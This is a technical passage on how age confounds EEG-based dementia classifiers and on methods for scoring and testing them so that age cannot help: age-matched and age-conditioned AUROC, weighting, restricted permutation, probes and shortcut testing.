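Suppose the disease signal gives an AUROC of 0.70 among people of the same age, which corresponds to a $d$ of 0.74. An age cue that gives an AUROC of 0.82 has a $d$ of 1.29. The squares are 0.55 and 1.68, which add up to 2.23, and age contributes three quarters of that sum. The overall $d$ is therefore 1.49, and the overall AUROC is 0.85.

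#### If the disease score itself changes with age

Many EEG signs of disease also change with age, as alpha frequency does, so the two scores usually won't be independent. Sabroso-Lasa and colleagues give a version of the formula for markers with a correlation $\rho$ that is the same in both groups:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{overall}} = \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d_{\text{age}}^2 + d_{\text{disease}}^2 - 2\rho\, d_{\text{age}}\, d_{\text{disease}}}{2(1-\rho^2)}}\right).$$

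Suppose an EEG score has an AUROC of 0.70 for all patients versus all controls, and its correlation with age within each group is 0.3. Combining the score with age then gives an AUROC of 0.83, rather than the 0.85 expected if the two were uncorrelated within groups. Part of the score's 0.70 came from the age gap, and among people of the same age its AUROC is only 0.60. If the correlation were −0.3, the age gap would mask some of the disease signal. The score's AUROC would then be 0.80 among people of the same age, and combining it with age would give 0.89.

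*Impact of correlation of predictors on discrimination of risk models* seems to find the opposite. In its simulations, the AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.68 as the correlation between two predictors increased from −0.2 to 0.4. The results differ because those simulations fixed the effect of each predictor after adjustment for the other, while Sabroso-Lasa and colleagues fixed how well each marker separates the groups by itself.

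For the age shortcut, the simplest solution is to define the disease signal as what remains among people of the same age. Then the squares of the two $d$ values can be added even when the original scores are correlated. This is valid only if the disease signal is equally strong at every age. A single value of $d$ cannot describe an EEG sign that separates patients from controls well at 60 but poorly at 85, when many healthy people show it too.

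Unequal spreads also complicate the combination. *Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate* (2019) explains that one weighted sum is the best way to combine normally distributed markers if their variances and correlations are the same in both groups. Otherwise, the best weights can depend on how many false alarms the user will accept. The overall AUROC of 0.85 is therefore an approximation, though CAUEEG's SDs of 8.1 and 9.5 are fairly close.

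### Why subtracting the age-only score does not work

In the example, the overall AUROC is 0.85 and age alone gives 0.82. The difference of 0.03 understates the EEG's disease signal, which we set at 0.70, or 0.20 above chance. AUROC gets harder to raise as it approaches its maximum of 1, because once age has put most pairs in the right order, a second source of information has few mistakes left to correct.

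How much a given disease signal adds therefore depends on the age gap:

| Disease signal: AUROC among people of the same age | Overall AUROC, two-year gap (age alone 0.56) | Overall AUROC, CAUEEG-sized gap (age alone 0.82) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

These values are also calculated. The same signal of 0.70 adds 0.15 in the first dataset and 0.03 in the second. A reader who compared only the overall scores would also think the second classifier was much better at detecting the disease.

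A marker can be clearly associated with an outcome and yet barely raise the AUROC, especially when the existing model already scores well. This problem is well known in risk prediction, and *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis* describes it as a paradox. In an example from *Alternative Performance Measures for Prediction Models*, the existing model had an AUROC of 0.822, almost exactly what age alone gives in CAUEEG. Adding a marker that was independent of the model's score raised the AUROC only to 0.841. By the formula for independent scores, a marker with an AUROC of about 0.65 on its own would have that effect.

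The subtraction can give a negative result even when a classifier detects a real sign of the disease. Suppose a classifier estimates age from the EEG with the 8-year error, which alone would give 0.75, and also detects a disease signal that alone would give 0.70. The best combination of the two gives 0.81, slightly below the 0.82 from knowing everyone's exact age. A positive result does not prove that a classifier detects disease, because the difference could come from sex or recording equipment if those also differ between the groups.

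In practice, working backwards through the formula from the overall and age-only scores gives an unreliable estimate of the disease signal, because small errors in the scores become large errors in the estimate. If the age-only score is exactly 0.82, an overall score of 0.85 implies a disease signal of about 0.69. But if the overall score is uncertain by 0.03 in each direction, the implied signal ranges from 0.50, which is no signal, to 0.77. Measuring the signal directly requires comparing patients with controls of the same age, as *Impact of Recording Conditions and Feature Fusion on Dementia Classification* aimed to do with an age-matched subset of CAUEEG.

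## How is a classifier scored so that age cannot help it?

There are four main ways to compare patients with controls of about the same age. Researchers can pair each patient with a similar control and discard everyone else, count only comparisons between patients and controls of similar age, score each age band separately, or weight the people in the test set so that the two groups' age distributions match. The same classifier can get quite different scores from these methods, partly because each method averages over a different mix of ages.

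### Pairing patients with controls

The researcher first chooses a caliper, the largest age difference allowed within a pair, and lists for each patient the controls of the same sex within that limit. A program then goes through the patients one at a time and pairs each with the listed control closest in age who is not yet paired. The test set excludes anyone left unpaired.

This "greedy" procedure can drop people unnecessarily. Suppose the caliper is three years, the patients are 70 and 74, and the controls are 67 and 72. If the 70-year-old is matched first and takes the 72-year-old control, no control within three years is left for the 74-year-old. Pairing 70 with 67 and 74 with 72 would have kept all four. An optimal matching algorithm keeps as many pairs as possible and, among the pairings that do so, chooses the one with the smallest total age difference. Greedy results depend on the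 order of the patients, so it is worth repeating the matching with several random orders.

Matching can exclude many people. Bindra and Panwar paired people in TUAB of the same sex and within five years of age, and kept 174 of the 253 people in the test set. In CAUEEG, which has 311 dementia patients and 459 controls, about 195 same-age pairs should be available if ages are normally distributed. Requiring the same sex would reduce that number. Below the age of about 73 there are enough controls for every patient, but above it patients outnumber controls, so many patients go unmatched. The matched patients would therefore average about 73 years, compared with 76.6 for all the dementia patients, and the score would measure performance on this younger group.

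How the researcher scores the matched pairs also matters. The classifier in the earlier example, with an overall AUROC of 0.85, combines CAUEEG's age cue with a disease signal that gives an AUROC of 0.70 among people of the same age. If we compare each matched patient only with their own partner, age cancels out and the patient scores higher in 70 percent of pairs. An ordinary AUROC compares every matched patient with every matched control, which gives 0.60 if ages are as spread out as before. Age no longer favours the patients as a group, but it still adds noise, because an 82-year-old control will often outscore a 65-year-old patient because of their age. Balanced accuracy with a single cut-off has the same problem, so both measures can understate how well a classifier detects the disease.

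### Age-conditioned AUROC

Age-conditioned AUROC applies the same within-pair comparison without assigning partners. The program lists every possible patient-control pair, discards those whose ages are too far apart, and computes the share of the remaining pairs in which the patient has the higher score. In the notation of the 2026 Challenge, $z$ is a person's score, $a$ is their age, and $x$ is 1 for patients and 0 for controls. PhysioNet defines the metric as

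$$P\left(z_i \ge z_j \;\middle|\; x_i = 1,\; x_j = 0,\; |a_i - a_j| \le \delta\right), \qquad \delta = 2 \text{ years}.$$

Suppose two patients aged 80 and 72 get scores of 0.90 and 0.60, and four controls aged 79, 71, 55 and 50 get 0.70, 0.65, 0.10 and 0.05. The 80-year-old patient outscores all four controls, and the 72-year-old outscores only the two youngest, so the overall AUROC is 6/8 = 0.75. The age-conditioned AUROC uses only the two patient-control pairs whose ages are within two years of each other. The 80-year-old patient outscores the 79-year-old control, but the 72-year-old patient scores below the 71-year-old control, so the age-conditioned AUROC is 1/2.

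The formula uses "≥", so a tie counts as a full win for the patient, and a program that gave everyone the same score would get a perfect 1. The usual AUROC counts a tie as half a win, which would give that program 0.5. Nejedly and colleagues describe the metric as the probability that the patient gets a *higher* score, which would give the program 0. The tie rule hardly matters for scores with many decimal places, but it can matter for a classifier with only a few risk levels. The Challenge's scoring script is public, so a team can find out which rule it applies by running it with the same score for everyone.

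#### Which ages count most

Patients with many controls near their own age appear in many pairs and count for more. If $f_1(a)$ and $f_0(a)$ are the age distributions of patients and controls, then with a narrow window the metric is approximately

$$\frac{\int \text{AUROC}(a)\, f_1(a)\, f_0(a)\, da}{\int f_1(a)\, f_0(a)\, da},$$

where $\text{AUROC}(a)$ is the classifier's AUROC among people of age $a$. The ages that count most are those at which both groups are common. In CAUEEG, these weights would centre on age 72, more than four years below the average dementia patient.

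#### Age differences inside the window

In the example with six people, each of the two close pairs consists of a patient and a control one year younger. A classifier that used only age would rank both pairs correctly and get an age-conditioned AUROC of 1. Two pairs are far too few for a real test, but the same thing happens in a milder form in large datasets. When patients are generally older than controls, the patient is also more likely to be the older one in a close pair. For normally distributed ages, the AUROC of age alone within the window is approximately

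$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-k\delta}}, \qquad k = \frac{m_1 - m_0}{s_1^2 + s_0^2},$$

where $m$ and $s$ are again the average ages and standard deviations of patients (1) and controls (0). For CAUEEG's normal and dementia groups, the calculated values are:

| Largest age difference allowed | Share of patient-control pairs that count | AUROC of age alone in those pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4% | 0.52 |
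| 2 years | 8% | 0.54 |
| 5 years | 21% | 0.59 |
| 10 years | 41% | 0.67 |
| No limit | 100% | 0.82 |

Nejedly and colleagues write that a model using only age would score at chance on the Challenge's metric. Cha, Choi and Cho say more cautiously in *Fusion of Age-Residualized Engineered Sleep Features with Raw EEG* that the two-year limit "substantially limits" the value of age, which fits the calculation better. In *SIREN*, Muñoz Pérez, Cañada Hinojosa and colleagues tested age alone on the Challenge's training data and found an average age-conditioned AUROC of 0.525 at the two smaller hospitals. Those hospitals had only 164 patients together, so 0.525 isn't clearly different from chance, but it is about what we would expect.

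Recorded ages can also hide age differences between patients and controls. PhysioNet recoded all ages above 89 as 90 to protect privacy, so a 97-year-old patient and a 90-year-old control count as the same age.

The five-year row is a worst case for one-to-one matching. A matching algorithm picks close partners when it can and uses the full five years only where controls are scarce, which in CAUEEG would be among the oldest people. Scoring age alone on the same pairs is a simple check for either method, and a score of 0.59 would mean the caliper is too wide.

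#### Counting people instead of pairs

A large number of pairs can make an age-conditioned score look more precise than it is. Zhou, Xie and colleagues, in *Integrating Sleep Foundation Model Representations and Digital Biomarkers*, compared people on how often a sleep-staging program was very uncertain around changes of sleep stage. In 20,390 patient-control pairs matched to within two years of age, the patient had the higher value 63.2 percent of the time. But the full training set has only 498 patients, so each must have appeared in about 40 pairs on average, or more if some patients had no close control. Pairs that share a patient are not independent, so the confidence interval should be computed by resampling people rather than pairs.

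Pooling predictions from cross-validation adds another problem, because some pairs then compare scores from different trained models, which may not be on the same scale. Nagaputra, Sheng and colleagues, in *Rank Inversion in PSG Model Selection under Leave-One-Site-Out Evaluation*, trained on two hospitals at a time, predicted the third, and pooled the three sets of predictions. When they compared two of their systems, dropping the pairs from different hospitals changed the gap between the systems by only about 1.4 percent. Scoring each hospital separately would avoid the problem, but one of the three had only 54 recordings.

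Age-conditioned AUROC controls only for age. Muñoz Pérez and colleagues got 0.582 from sex, body mass index and race alone. The hospital may also affect the score. In *Predicting Future Cognitive Impairment Using Whole-Night Sleep-Derived Outcomes*, Ehrlich, Bäcker and colleagues report a model with an age-conditioned AUROC of 0.804 on held-out patients from the training hospitals and 0.612 at a hospital not used in training. Counts in Cha and colleagues show that the share of patients ranged from 6.5 to 16 percent across the three training hospitals, so recognising the hospital could have helped the model on the held-out patients. The lower score at the new hospital could also have come from differences in equipment.

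### Scoring within age bands

A researcher can also divide the test set into age bands, such as 60–69 and 70–79, compute the score in each, and average the results. A simple average gives every band equal importance, while weighting each band by its number of patients describes the patient group as a whole.

Each age band needs enough patients and enough controls. Wide bands make this easier but leave age differences that can help the classifier. *R1 Q10*, a reply to a journal referee who had asked for age-specific results, uses ten-year bands. In CAUEEG, age alone would have an AUROC of about 0.61 among people between 70 and 80, because the patients in that band tend to be older than the controls. Narrower bands reduce this effect, but the youngest and oldest bands may then have too few patients or too few controls to score.

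Age bands show at which ages a classifier works. A single age-conditioned AUROC of 0.65 could mean 0.65 at every age, or 0.80 among people in their sixties and 0.50 among people in their eighties. Xu similarly notes in *Site-Aware Stacking for Cross-Center Cognitive Risk Modeling From Overnight Polysomnography* that comparing people of similar age does not establish that a model performs equally well for different groups.

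The schizophrenia-versus-depression classifier of Sarisik and colleagues used one cut-off for all ages. Its balanced accuracy averaged about 51 percent across the five age bands, but it might still have ranked people within a band better than chance. An AUROC computed in each band would have shown whether it did.

### Weighting the test subjects

Weighting keeps everyone in the test set but counts some people more than others. The researcher first estimates $p_a$, the share of patients among people of age $a$, using age bands or a regression. Each patient then gets a weight of $1/p_a$ and each control a weight of $1/(1-p_a)$, so people who are unusual for their age count more. With these weights, both groups have the same age distribution as the test set as a whole. The weighted AUROC is

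$$\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} w_i w_j \,[z_i > z_j]}{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} w_i w_j},$$

where $i$ runs over patients, $j$ over controls, and the bracket is 1 if the patient scores higher and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a test set has 30 patients and 10 controls over 70, and 10 patients and 30 controls under 70. Older patients get a weight of 40/30 = 1.33 and younger patients 40/10 = 4, while the controls get the reverse. Patients and controls then each have a total weight of 40 in each age group. Weighting makes the score less precise. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, which here is 30 for the 40 patients and 30 for the 40 controls.

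The researcher can also weight only the controls, by $p_a/(1-p_a)$, so that their ages match the patients'. The score then covers the full patient group, including the oldest patients, whom matching would discard. But the score relies heavily on a few old controls. In CAUEEG, an 85-year-old control would count about 37 times as much as a 60-year-old one, and the 459 controls would have an effective sample size of about 140.

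The Challenge's other new metric, a reward for yes-or-no predictions, turns out to be a form of weighting. A correct prediction earns $1/p_a - 1$ points for a patient and $1/(1-p_a) - 1$ for a control, and every wrong prediction costs one point. The average reward at age $a$ is therefore

$$p_a \cdot \frac{\text{sens}(a)}{p_a} + (1-p_a)\cdot\frac{\text{spec}(a)}{1-p_a} - 1 = \text{sens}(a) + \text{spec}(a) - 1,$$

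where $\text{sens}(a)$ and $\text{spec}(a)$ are the shares of patients and of controls of that age whom the classifier gets right. Perfect predictions earn 1. A rule such as "everyone over 75 is a patient" earns 0, because at any given age it gets all of one group right and all of the other wrong. Averaged over the test set, the reward is twice the age-specific balanced accuracy, minus 1. PhysioNet takes $p_a$ from the training set, so this holds exactly only if patients are equally common at each age in the test hospital.

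The official entry by Nejedly and colleagues classified 91 percent of people correctly but had a reward of only 0.034, equivalent to an average balanced accuracy of about 0.52 within each age. According to the PhysioNet Challenge announcement, the new metrics are meant to reward algorithms for finding younger patients, and the reward does so very strongly. If 2 percent of people at some age are patients, finding one earns 49 points, while correctly classifying a control earns 0.02. In a test set of 1,000 people, finding or missing that patient would change the average reward by 0.05.

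Weighting also does not remove noise from age. The weighted AUROC and the reward both compare people of different ages or apply one cut-off to them all, so a classifier that relies on age can score lower than it would on its disease signal alone.

### When the ages hardly overlap

All these methods need some patients and controls of the same age. Suppose the patients are on average 30 years older than the controls, with a standard deviation of 9 years in each group. Fewer than 1 percent of patient-control pairs would be within two years of each other in age, compared with 9 percent if the average difference were ten years. With equal group sizes, only about one patient in ten could be matched with a control of the same age. The matched pairs would consist of the youngest patients and the oldest controls, who are not typical of their groups.

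The caliper would also work badly, because age alone would have an AUROC of 0.59 with a two-year caliper and 0.72 with a five-year one. A caliper acceptable in one dataset can therefore leave a strong age cue in another. Weighting would make the score depend on one or two of the oldest controls. A researcher with such a dataset can either report results only for the ages that both groups share or recruit older controls. If the dataset contains no healthy 80-year-olds, no metric can show how well the classifier would distinguish them from 80-year-old patients.

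### Matching the training set as well

Matching the groups by age only in the test set measures how much of an existing classifier's score remains when age can't help it. The classifier is unchanged and may still rely on age. This is the right test for a published model or one already in use.

Matching the training set as well changes what the classifier learns. If half of the people at every age are patients, knowing someone's age doesn't help to predict the label, so training doesn't reward the use of features that only reflect age. The result shows how well a classifier can learn the disease when age doesn't help. The test set must still be matched, though. Alpha also slows in healthy ageing, so a classifier that learned to use slow alpha from matched data would still score higher on a test set with older patients and younger controls.

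However, matching leaves fewer people to learn from. Some Challenge teams avoided this by keeping everyone and training on comparisons between people of similar age. Ehrlich and colleagues penalised one of their models when it ranked a control above a patient whose age was within two years of the control's. Zhou and colleagues added a similar component, along with weights for age groups, and their age-conditioned AUROC rose from 0.595 to 0.626. They made both changes between the same two entries, so their separate effects are unknown.

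### Other reasons for a lower score

The fall in a classifier's score after age matching may not equal the size of the age shortcut, because matching also changes who is in the test set, and the remaining patients may be harder to recognise. In the Challenge data, the classifier from Muñoz Pérez and colleagues scored 0.625 for mild cognitive impairment and 0.735 to 0.759 for the various types of dementia. People with mild cognitive impairment made up 31 percent of the patients. If matching raised that share to 60 percent, because these patients tend to be younger and easier to match, the score would fall by about 0.035 even if the classifier did not use age.

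The disease may also be harder to detect at the ages most common after matching, for example if healthy people at those ages often have slow alpha too. The older controls who remain may be less healthy than the younger ones excluded by matching, which would make them harder to distinguish from patients.

When the researcher also matches the training set, the classifier may do worse because it has fewer examples to learn from. The Challenge papers give a rough idea of how much this can matter. One system by Nagaputra and colleagues had an age-conditioned AUROC of 0.522 when trained on 246 recordings, 0.664 when trained on 911, and 0.562 when trained on 1,049. The system by Cha and colleagues also did worst when trained on the fewest people. However, each of these scores comes from a different hospital, so we can't be sure that training size explains the differences.

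To measure the effect of having less data, the researcher can draw many random subsets, each with as many patients and controls as the matched set but without matching their ages, and train and test on each one exactly as with the matched set. If the score is 0.80 with all the data, 0.77 with random subsets and 0.70 with the matched set, then 0.03 of the fall comes from having less data and 0.07 from the change in who is included. This control matters most when the training set shrinks, because a smaller test set makes the score less certain but does not lower it on average.

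The random subset does not rule out milder cases as an explanation, because its mix of patients differs from the matched set's. For a classifier that is already trained, a better comparison keeps the same patients and changes only the controls. Each matched patient gets a second partner, chosen at random from all controls of the same sex. The researcher then compares how often patients score higher than their age-matched partner with how often they score higher than the random one. Since the patients are the same, the severity of their illness can't explain the difference, although the health of the older controls still might.

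This design also makes a paired confidence interval easy to compute. The researcher resamples the patients with replacement, keeping each patient with both partners, recomputes the difference between the two percentages, and repeats this a few thousand times. The interval spans the middle 95 percent of these differences. Pairing narrows the interval because a patient who is easy to recognise raises both percentages, and this shared variation cancels in the difference. If each percentage has a standard error of 3 points, the standard error of the difference is 4.2 points when the two are independent and 1.9 when their correlation is 0.8.

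Studies often omit confidence intervals, and small falls in accuracy are hard to interpret without them. Bindra and Panwar's matched test set from TUAB has 87 pairs, which gives a 95 percent interval of roughly ±0.07 around the balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy fell by 0.037 after matching, little more than half that margin.

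## How can one test whether a trained classifier relies on age?

A classifier that scores lower on age-matched patients and controls may have relied on age, but the drop can have other causes. Other tests examine the classifier's errors, its internal representation, or its behaviour when a researcher changes how much age information it has. Some take minutes but can only suggest that the classifier relies on age, while others show directly whether age information affects its diagnosis.

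### The age-only baseline and errors by age

The simplest test is to train a classifier on chronological age alone, using the same training and test people as the EEG classifier, and compare the two scores. The age classifier should be able to detect a diagnosis that is common among both the youngest and the oldest people, for instance by estimating the share of patients in each age band.

The test is most informative when the baseline is near chance. If age doesn't separate patients from controls, signs of age in the EEG can't either, because they contain no more information about age than the age itself. The sample must be large enough to show that the baseline is near chance, though. With 50 patients and 50 controls, the 95 percent interval around an AUROC of 0.5 is about ±0.11. If the baseline is high, like the 0.82 calculated for CAUEEG, the test can't show whether a classifier that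 scores 0.80 uses age, disease or both.

The pattern of errors is more informative. Suppose a classifier estimated age from the EEG with a random error of 8 years (SD) and diagnosed dementia whenever its estimate was above 71. It would flag 87 percent of 80-year-olds and 8 percent of 60-year-olds, so it would wrongly flag many old controls and miss most young patients. At any given age, it would flag patients and controls equally often. The schizophrenia-versus-depression classifier of Sarisik and colleagues came close to this among people under 26.

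A researcher can look for this pattern by plotting the share of people flagged at each age, with separate curves for patients and controls. The distance between the curves shows how well the classifier distinguishes patients from controls of the same age, and their slope shows how its decisions vary with age. But a slope doesn't prove that the classifier learned an age shortcut. A classifier that relied only on slow alpha, a real sign of dementia, would also flag many healthy 80-year-olds. Younger patients might also be harder to recognise because their disease is milder.

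### What a probe can show

Probing, which NeuroAtlas used to compare foundation models, can also show whether a diagnostic network's representation contains information about age. The researcher fits a simple regression that predicts age from the numbers the trained network computes just before its final decision.

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, probed networks that detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays. The networks had not been trained to predict age, but a probe could predict it from them with an average error of 11.9 years. Guessing the average age gave an error of 13.6 years, and a network trained to predict age had an error of 6.4. The probe therefore improved on guessing by about a quarter as much as the age-trained network did.

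Recovering age from the networks' representations with a probe doesn't show that the networks used age. The final decision is usually a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation. If one number reflects the disease and another reflects age, but the age number has a weight of zero, a probe will recover age perfectly even though that number has no effect on the diagnosis.

Brown and colleagues showed the difference with two altered training sets. In the biased set, people with effusion were on average 11.2 years older than people without it, while in the balanced set the ages were similar. The researchers compared networks from which a probe could predict age about equally well, with an error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. The networks' performance differed by an average of 47 percent per decade of patients' age after training on the biased set, and by 1.6 percent after training on the balanced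 set.

Saliency maps can't show that a classifier uses age either. These maps highlight the electrodes, moments or frequencies that seem to have contributed most to a score. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) points out that such methods report correlations between inputs and predictions, which don't establish what a model uses. Even a perfectly accurate map wouldn't settle the question, because if it highlighted slow alpha activity at the back of the head, for example, the classifier could be responding to dementia or to normal ageing.

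#### Dataset identity

Zare's negative-control protocol produced the most extreme probing result for EEG, telling two datasets apart with an AUROC of 1.000 using any of five foundation models. The result held when Zare used 88 recordings from each dataset. For one model, REVE, the AUROC was still above 0.999 when Zare also restricted the frequencies and put all recordings on the same amplitude scale.

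The models' diagnostic scores could not have come from dataset membership, because Zare trained and tested each diagnostic classifier within a single dataset, where membership was the same for everyone. Age does vary within a dataset, so a classifier can use it. The result matters for age mainly in pooled datasets, where the source of a recording can also indicate the person's approximate age.

Zare's protocol has four controls. Zare compared the foundation models with stronger hand-designed features, with the same networks given random weights, and with classifiers trained on shuffled labels, and also adapted a model to a task using scrambled labels. No model's advantage met all of Zare's conditions on any of the six tasks. On CAUEEG, REVE scored 0.570 with its pretrained weights and 0.667 with random ones, while simple hand-designed features scored 0.734.

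None of these controls removes age. Hand-designed spectral features contain signs of age, and the output of a random network probably does too. A foundation model could beat both just by estimating age more accurately.

#### Personal identity

The Identity Trap study by Lin and colleagues measured how strongly representations differ from person to person. It covered three foundation models (LaBraM, CBraMod and REVE) and four small datasets, on mental arithmetic, sleep deprivation, Alzheimer's disease and chronic stress. Each model turned every five-second segment of EEG into a list of 200 or 512 numbers. Lin and colleagues then calculated the share of the variance that lay between people:

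$$f_{\text{subject}} = \frac{\sum_s n_s \lVert \bar{x}_s - \bar{x} \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert x_i - \bar{x} \rVert^2}.$$

Here $x_i$ is the list for segment $i$, $\bar{x}_s$ is the average for person $s$, who has $n_s$ segments, and $\bar{x}$ is the overall average. The share is 0 if everyone has the same average and 1 if each person's segments are all identical. It was between 18 and 59 percent in the 12 combinations of model and dataset.

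These shares were 13 to 89 times what random numbers would give. The range is wide partly because the datasets differ in size. With $S$ people and $N$ segments, random numbers give a share of about $(S-1)/(N-1)$, which is 2.1 percent for the arithmetic data and 0.7 percent for the Alzheimer's data, which have many more segments. Exceeding the random share is also easy, because segments from one person resemble each other in almost any description of an EEG.

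Fine-tuning, which adjusts the whole network to a task, raised the between-person share in all 12 combinations, by 10 to 63 percentage points. In the Alzheimer's data, that share reached 79 to 82 percent. The share between diagnostic groups rose much less, from 5–7 percent to 5–13 percent.

Lin and colleagues did not measure age. Age is constant during a recording, so average differences in age contribute to the between-person share, but so do diagnosis, skull thickness and electrode placement. The study therefore shows that an age cue could be large, but not how large it is. Splitting the data by person does not remove such a cue, because people in the training and test sets can share a trait such as old age.

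### Shuffling diagnoses among people of similar age

Researchers often check a classifier by shuffling the diagnoses at random, retraining it, recording its score, and repeating this many times. This tests the null hypothesis that the recordings and diagnoses are unrelated. In Zare's Alzheimer's task, a classifier based on the foundation model BIOT had an AUROC of 0.836. With shuffled diagnoses the average was 0.503, and none of the 100 shuffles scored as high as the real diagnoses.

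Passing a label-shuffling test makes it unlikely that a classifier's accuracy is due to chance, but doesn't rule out an age shortcut. Shuffling breaks the link between diagnosis and age along with every other link, so a classifier that used only age would pass. In Zare's seizure-detection task, everyone contributed segments both with and without a seizure, so Zare shuffled labels within each person, which keeps age constant. Researchers can't do this for dementia, because all of a person's segments have the same label.

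Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2018), in *Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health*, instead shuffled diagnoses only among people of similar age. The procedure, called restricted permutation, is as follows:

1. Divide people into age bands.
2. Shuffle the diagnoses within each band, separately in the training and test sets.
3. Train the classifier on the shuffled training set and score it on the shuffled test set.
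4. Repeat many times, and compare the resulting scores with the real one.

The number of patients in each band stays the same, so older people are still more likely to have a patient label. But within a band, the labels are now unrelated to the recordings. The null hypothesis is that, among people in the same band, the recording contains no information about the diagnosis.

In the earlier example, 30 patients and 10 controls are over 70, and 10 patients and 30 controls are under 70. If the recording reveals only whether someone is over 70, the classifier's AUROC with the real labels is 0.75. Ordinary shuffling gives an average of 0.5, so the classifier appears to have learned something about the disease. Restricted shuffling also gives 0.75, which correctly shows that the classifier has learned nothing about the disease.

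Chaibub Neto and colleagues used the test on a smartphone study of Parkinson's disease in which patients tended to be older than controls. Their classifiers analysed 30 seconds of motion-sensor data from people walking and had AUROCs above 0.81. When diagnoses were shuffled within groups of the same sex and age band, the average AUROC was still about 0.7. In a subset matched on age and sex, this average was about 0.5.

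The age bands need to be narrow, because bands that are too wide underestimate the score that age can produce and so make a classifier look better than it is. *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding* (2018) states the key assumption, that diagnoses are exchangeable within each band under the null hypothesis. This fails if the oldest people in a band are more likely to be patients than the youngest. In the Parkinson's data, two bands (18–58 and 59–99) gave much lower scores from shuffled diagnoses than four bands did, while adding a fifth made no further difference.

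#### The shuffled score is not age's share

A shuffled score of 0.7 might seem to measure how much of the performance comes from age. The same research group showed that this interpretation is wrong when the recording also contains signs of the disease. Chaibub Neto, Tummalacherla and colleagues (2019), in *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders*, analysed a simple linear case with one feature $X$, age $A$ and diagnosis $Y$, all scaled to have a variance of 1. After restricted shuffling, the average covariance between the feature and the diagnosis is

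$$\theta_{XA}\theta_{AY} + \theta_{XY}\theta_{AY}^2.$$

Here $\theta_{XA}$ is the effect of age on the feature, $\theta_{XY}$ is the effect of the disease on it, and $\theta_{AY}$ is the correlation between age and diagnosis. Only the first term is age's contribution. The second arises because older people are more often ill and so, as a group, show more signs of the disease. Shuffling within age bands preserves this difference between the bands.

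The error can be large. In the example with 80 people, if the recording revealed the diagnosis perfectly and age had no effect of its own on the recording, restricted shuffling would still give an average AUROC of about 0.63. A shuffled score above 0.5 therefore doesn't prove that a classifier uses age. Restricted shuffling remains a valid test of whether the recording contains signs of the disease, because under the null hypothesis that it contains none, $\theta_{XY}$ is zero and the second term disappears.

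### The partial confounder test

*Statistical quantification of confounding bias in predictive modelling* (Spisak, 2021) proposes two tests that need only each person's age, diagnosis and score from the trained classifier. The partial confounder test checks whether the score depends on age among people with the same diagnosis. The null hypothesis is that the score does not, written $\hat{y} \perp a \mid y$, where $\hat{y}$ is the score, $a$ is age and $y$ is the diagnosis.

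A test for reliance on age must hold the diagnosis constant, because a classifier's scores can correlate with age even if it doesn't rely on age. In CAUEEG, the dementia patients are older than the normal subjects, so even a perfect classifier for dementia against normal would have scores that correlate with age at about 0.53.

The test first estimates how age depends on diagnosis. It then rearranges the ages many times while preserving this relationship, so patients still tend to get the older ages. With only two diagnoses, this is close to shuffling ages separately among patients and among controls. For the real ages and each rearrangement, the test computes $R^2$, the share of the variance in the classifier's scores that age explains. The p-value is the proportion of rearrangements with a higher $R^2$ than the real ages.

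Spisak's full confounder test has the opposite null hypothesis, that age accounts for all of the classifier's performance ($\hat{y} \perp y \mid a$). The test rearranges the diagnoses while preserving their relationship with age. This resembles restricted permutation but needs no age bands or retraining.

Spisak, for example, tested a model that predicts intelligence-test scores from brain scans of 999 people. Age group explained 1.1 percent of the variance in the real scores but 3.4 percent in the predicted ones. Both tests gave p-values below 0.0001, so the predictions depended partly, but not entirely, on age.

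A small study can easily miss such a dependence. In Spisak's simulations where age explained about 4 percent of the variance in scores, the partial test detected the effect 94 to 100 percent of the time with 1,000 people, but only 7 to 44 percent of the time with 50. A non-significant result from an EEG study of that size is therefore weak evidence that the classifier does not rely on age.

A significant result on the partial confounder test shows that scores vary with age among people with the same diagnosis. This would happen if the classifier used slow alpha as a sign of dementia, but it could also happen if older patients were more severely ill and the classifier detected severity. According to the causal analysis by Chaibub Neto and colleagues, scores should still vary with age within each diagnosis after matching, because matching removes the link between age and diagnosis but not the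 effect of age on the recording. They found this pattern in the matched Parkinson's data. The test can therefore flag a classifier even when its training data did not favor an age shortcut.

### Changing how strongly a network encodes age

Changing how strongly a classifier encodes age can show whether age information causes its behaviour. In Brown and colleagues' shortcut testing, a network has a shared part that processes the image and two outputs, one for the diagnosis and one for age. Errors in both outputs adjust the shared part during training, and the researcher multiplies the adjustment from the age output by a chosen number. The network encodes age more strongly if this number is positive and less strongly if it is negative.

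Brown and colleagues trained 125 networks to detect effusion, five at each of 25 settings. For each, they measured the AUROC, how well a new probe could predict age, and how much the rates of correct detections and false alarms changed with patients' age. If the networks use age as a shortcut, those that encode age less should perform more evenly across ages. The probe's error would then be negatively correlated with the unevenness in performance.

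| Training data | Age difference between people with and without effusion | Average AUROC | Correlation between probe error and unevenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | removed | 0.883 | 0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.882 | −0.22 (p = 0.016) |
| Biased | 11.2 years | 0.901 | −0.67 (p < 0.001) |

The method detected a strong shortcut where Brown and colleagues had created one and no significant shortcut where they had removed the age difference. The biased data raised the AUROC by only about 0.02, so the shortcut would have been hard to detect from the AUROC alone. Reducing the age information in the networks trained on biased data roughly halved the unevenness and only slightly lowered their performance.

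A skin-disease classifier gave a less clear result. In its training data, people with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than people with other conditions. The network encoded age strongly and often missed acne in older people, which looks like an age shortcut. But when the strength of the age encoding was changed, it did not correlate significantly with the unevenness (−0.18, p = 0.07), and Brown and colleagues concluded that a shortcut was not the cause. That correlation is close to the −0.22 they took as evidence of a shortcut in the original X-ray data, so the two cases differ less than the conclusions suggest.

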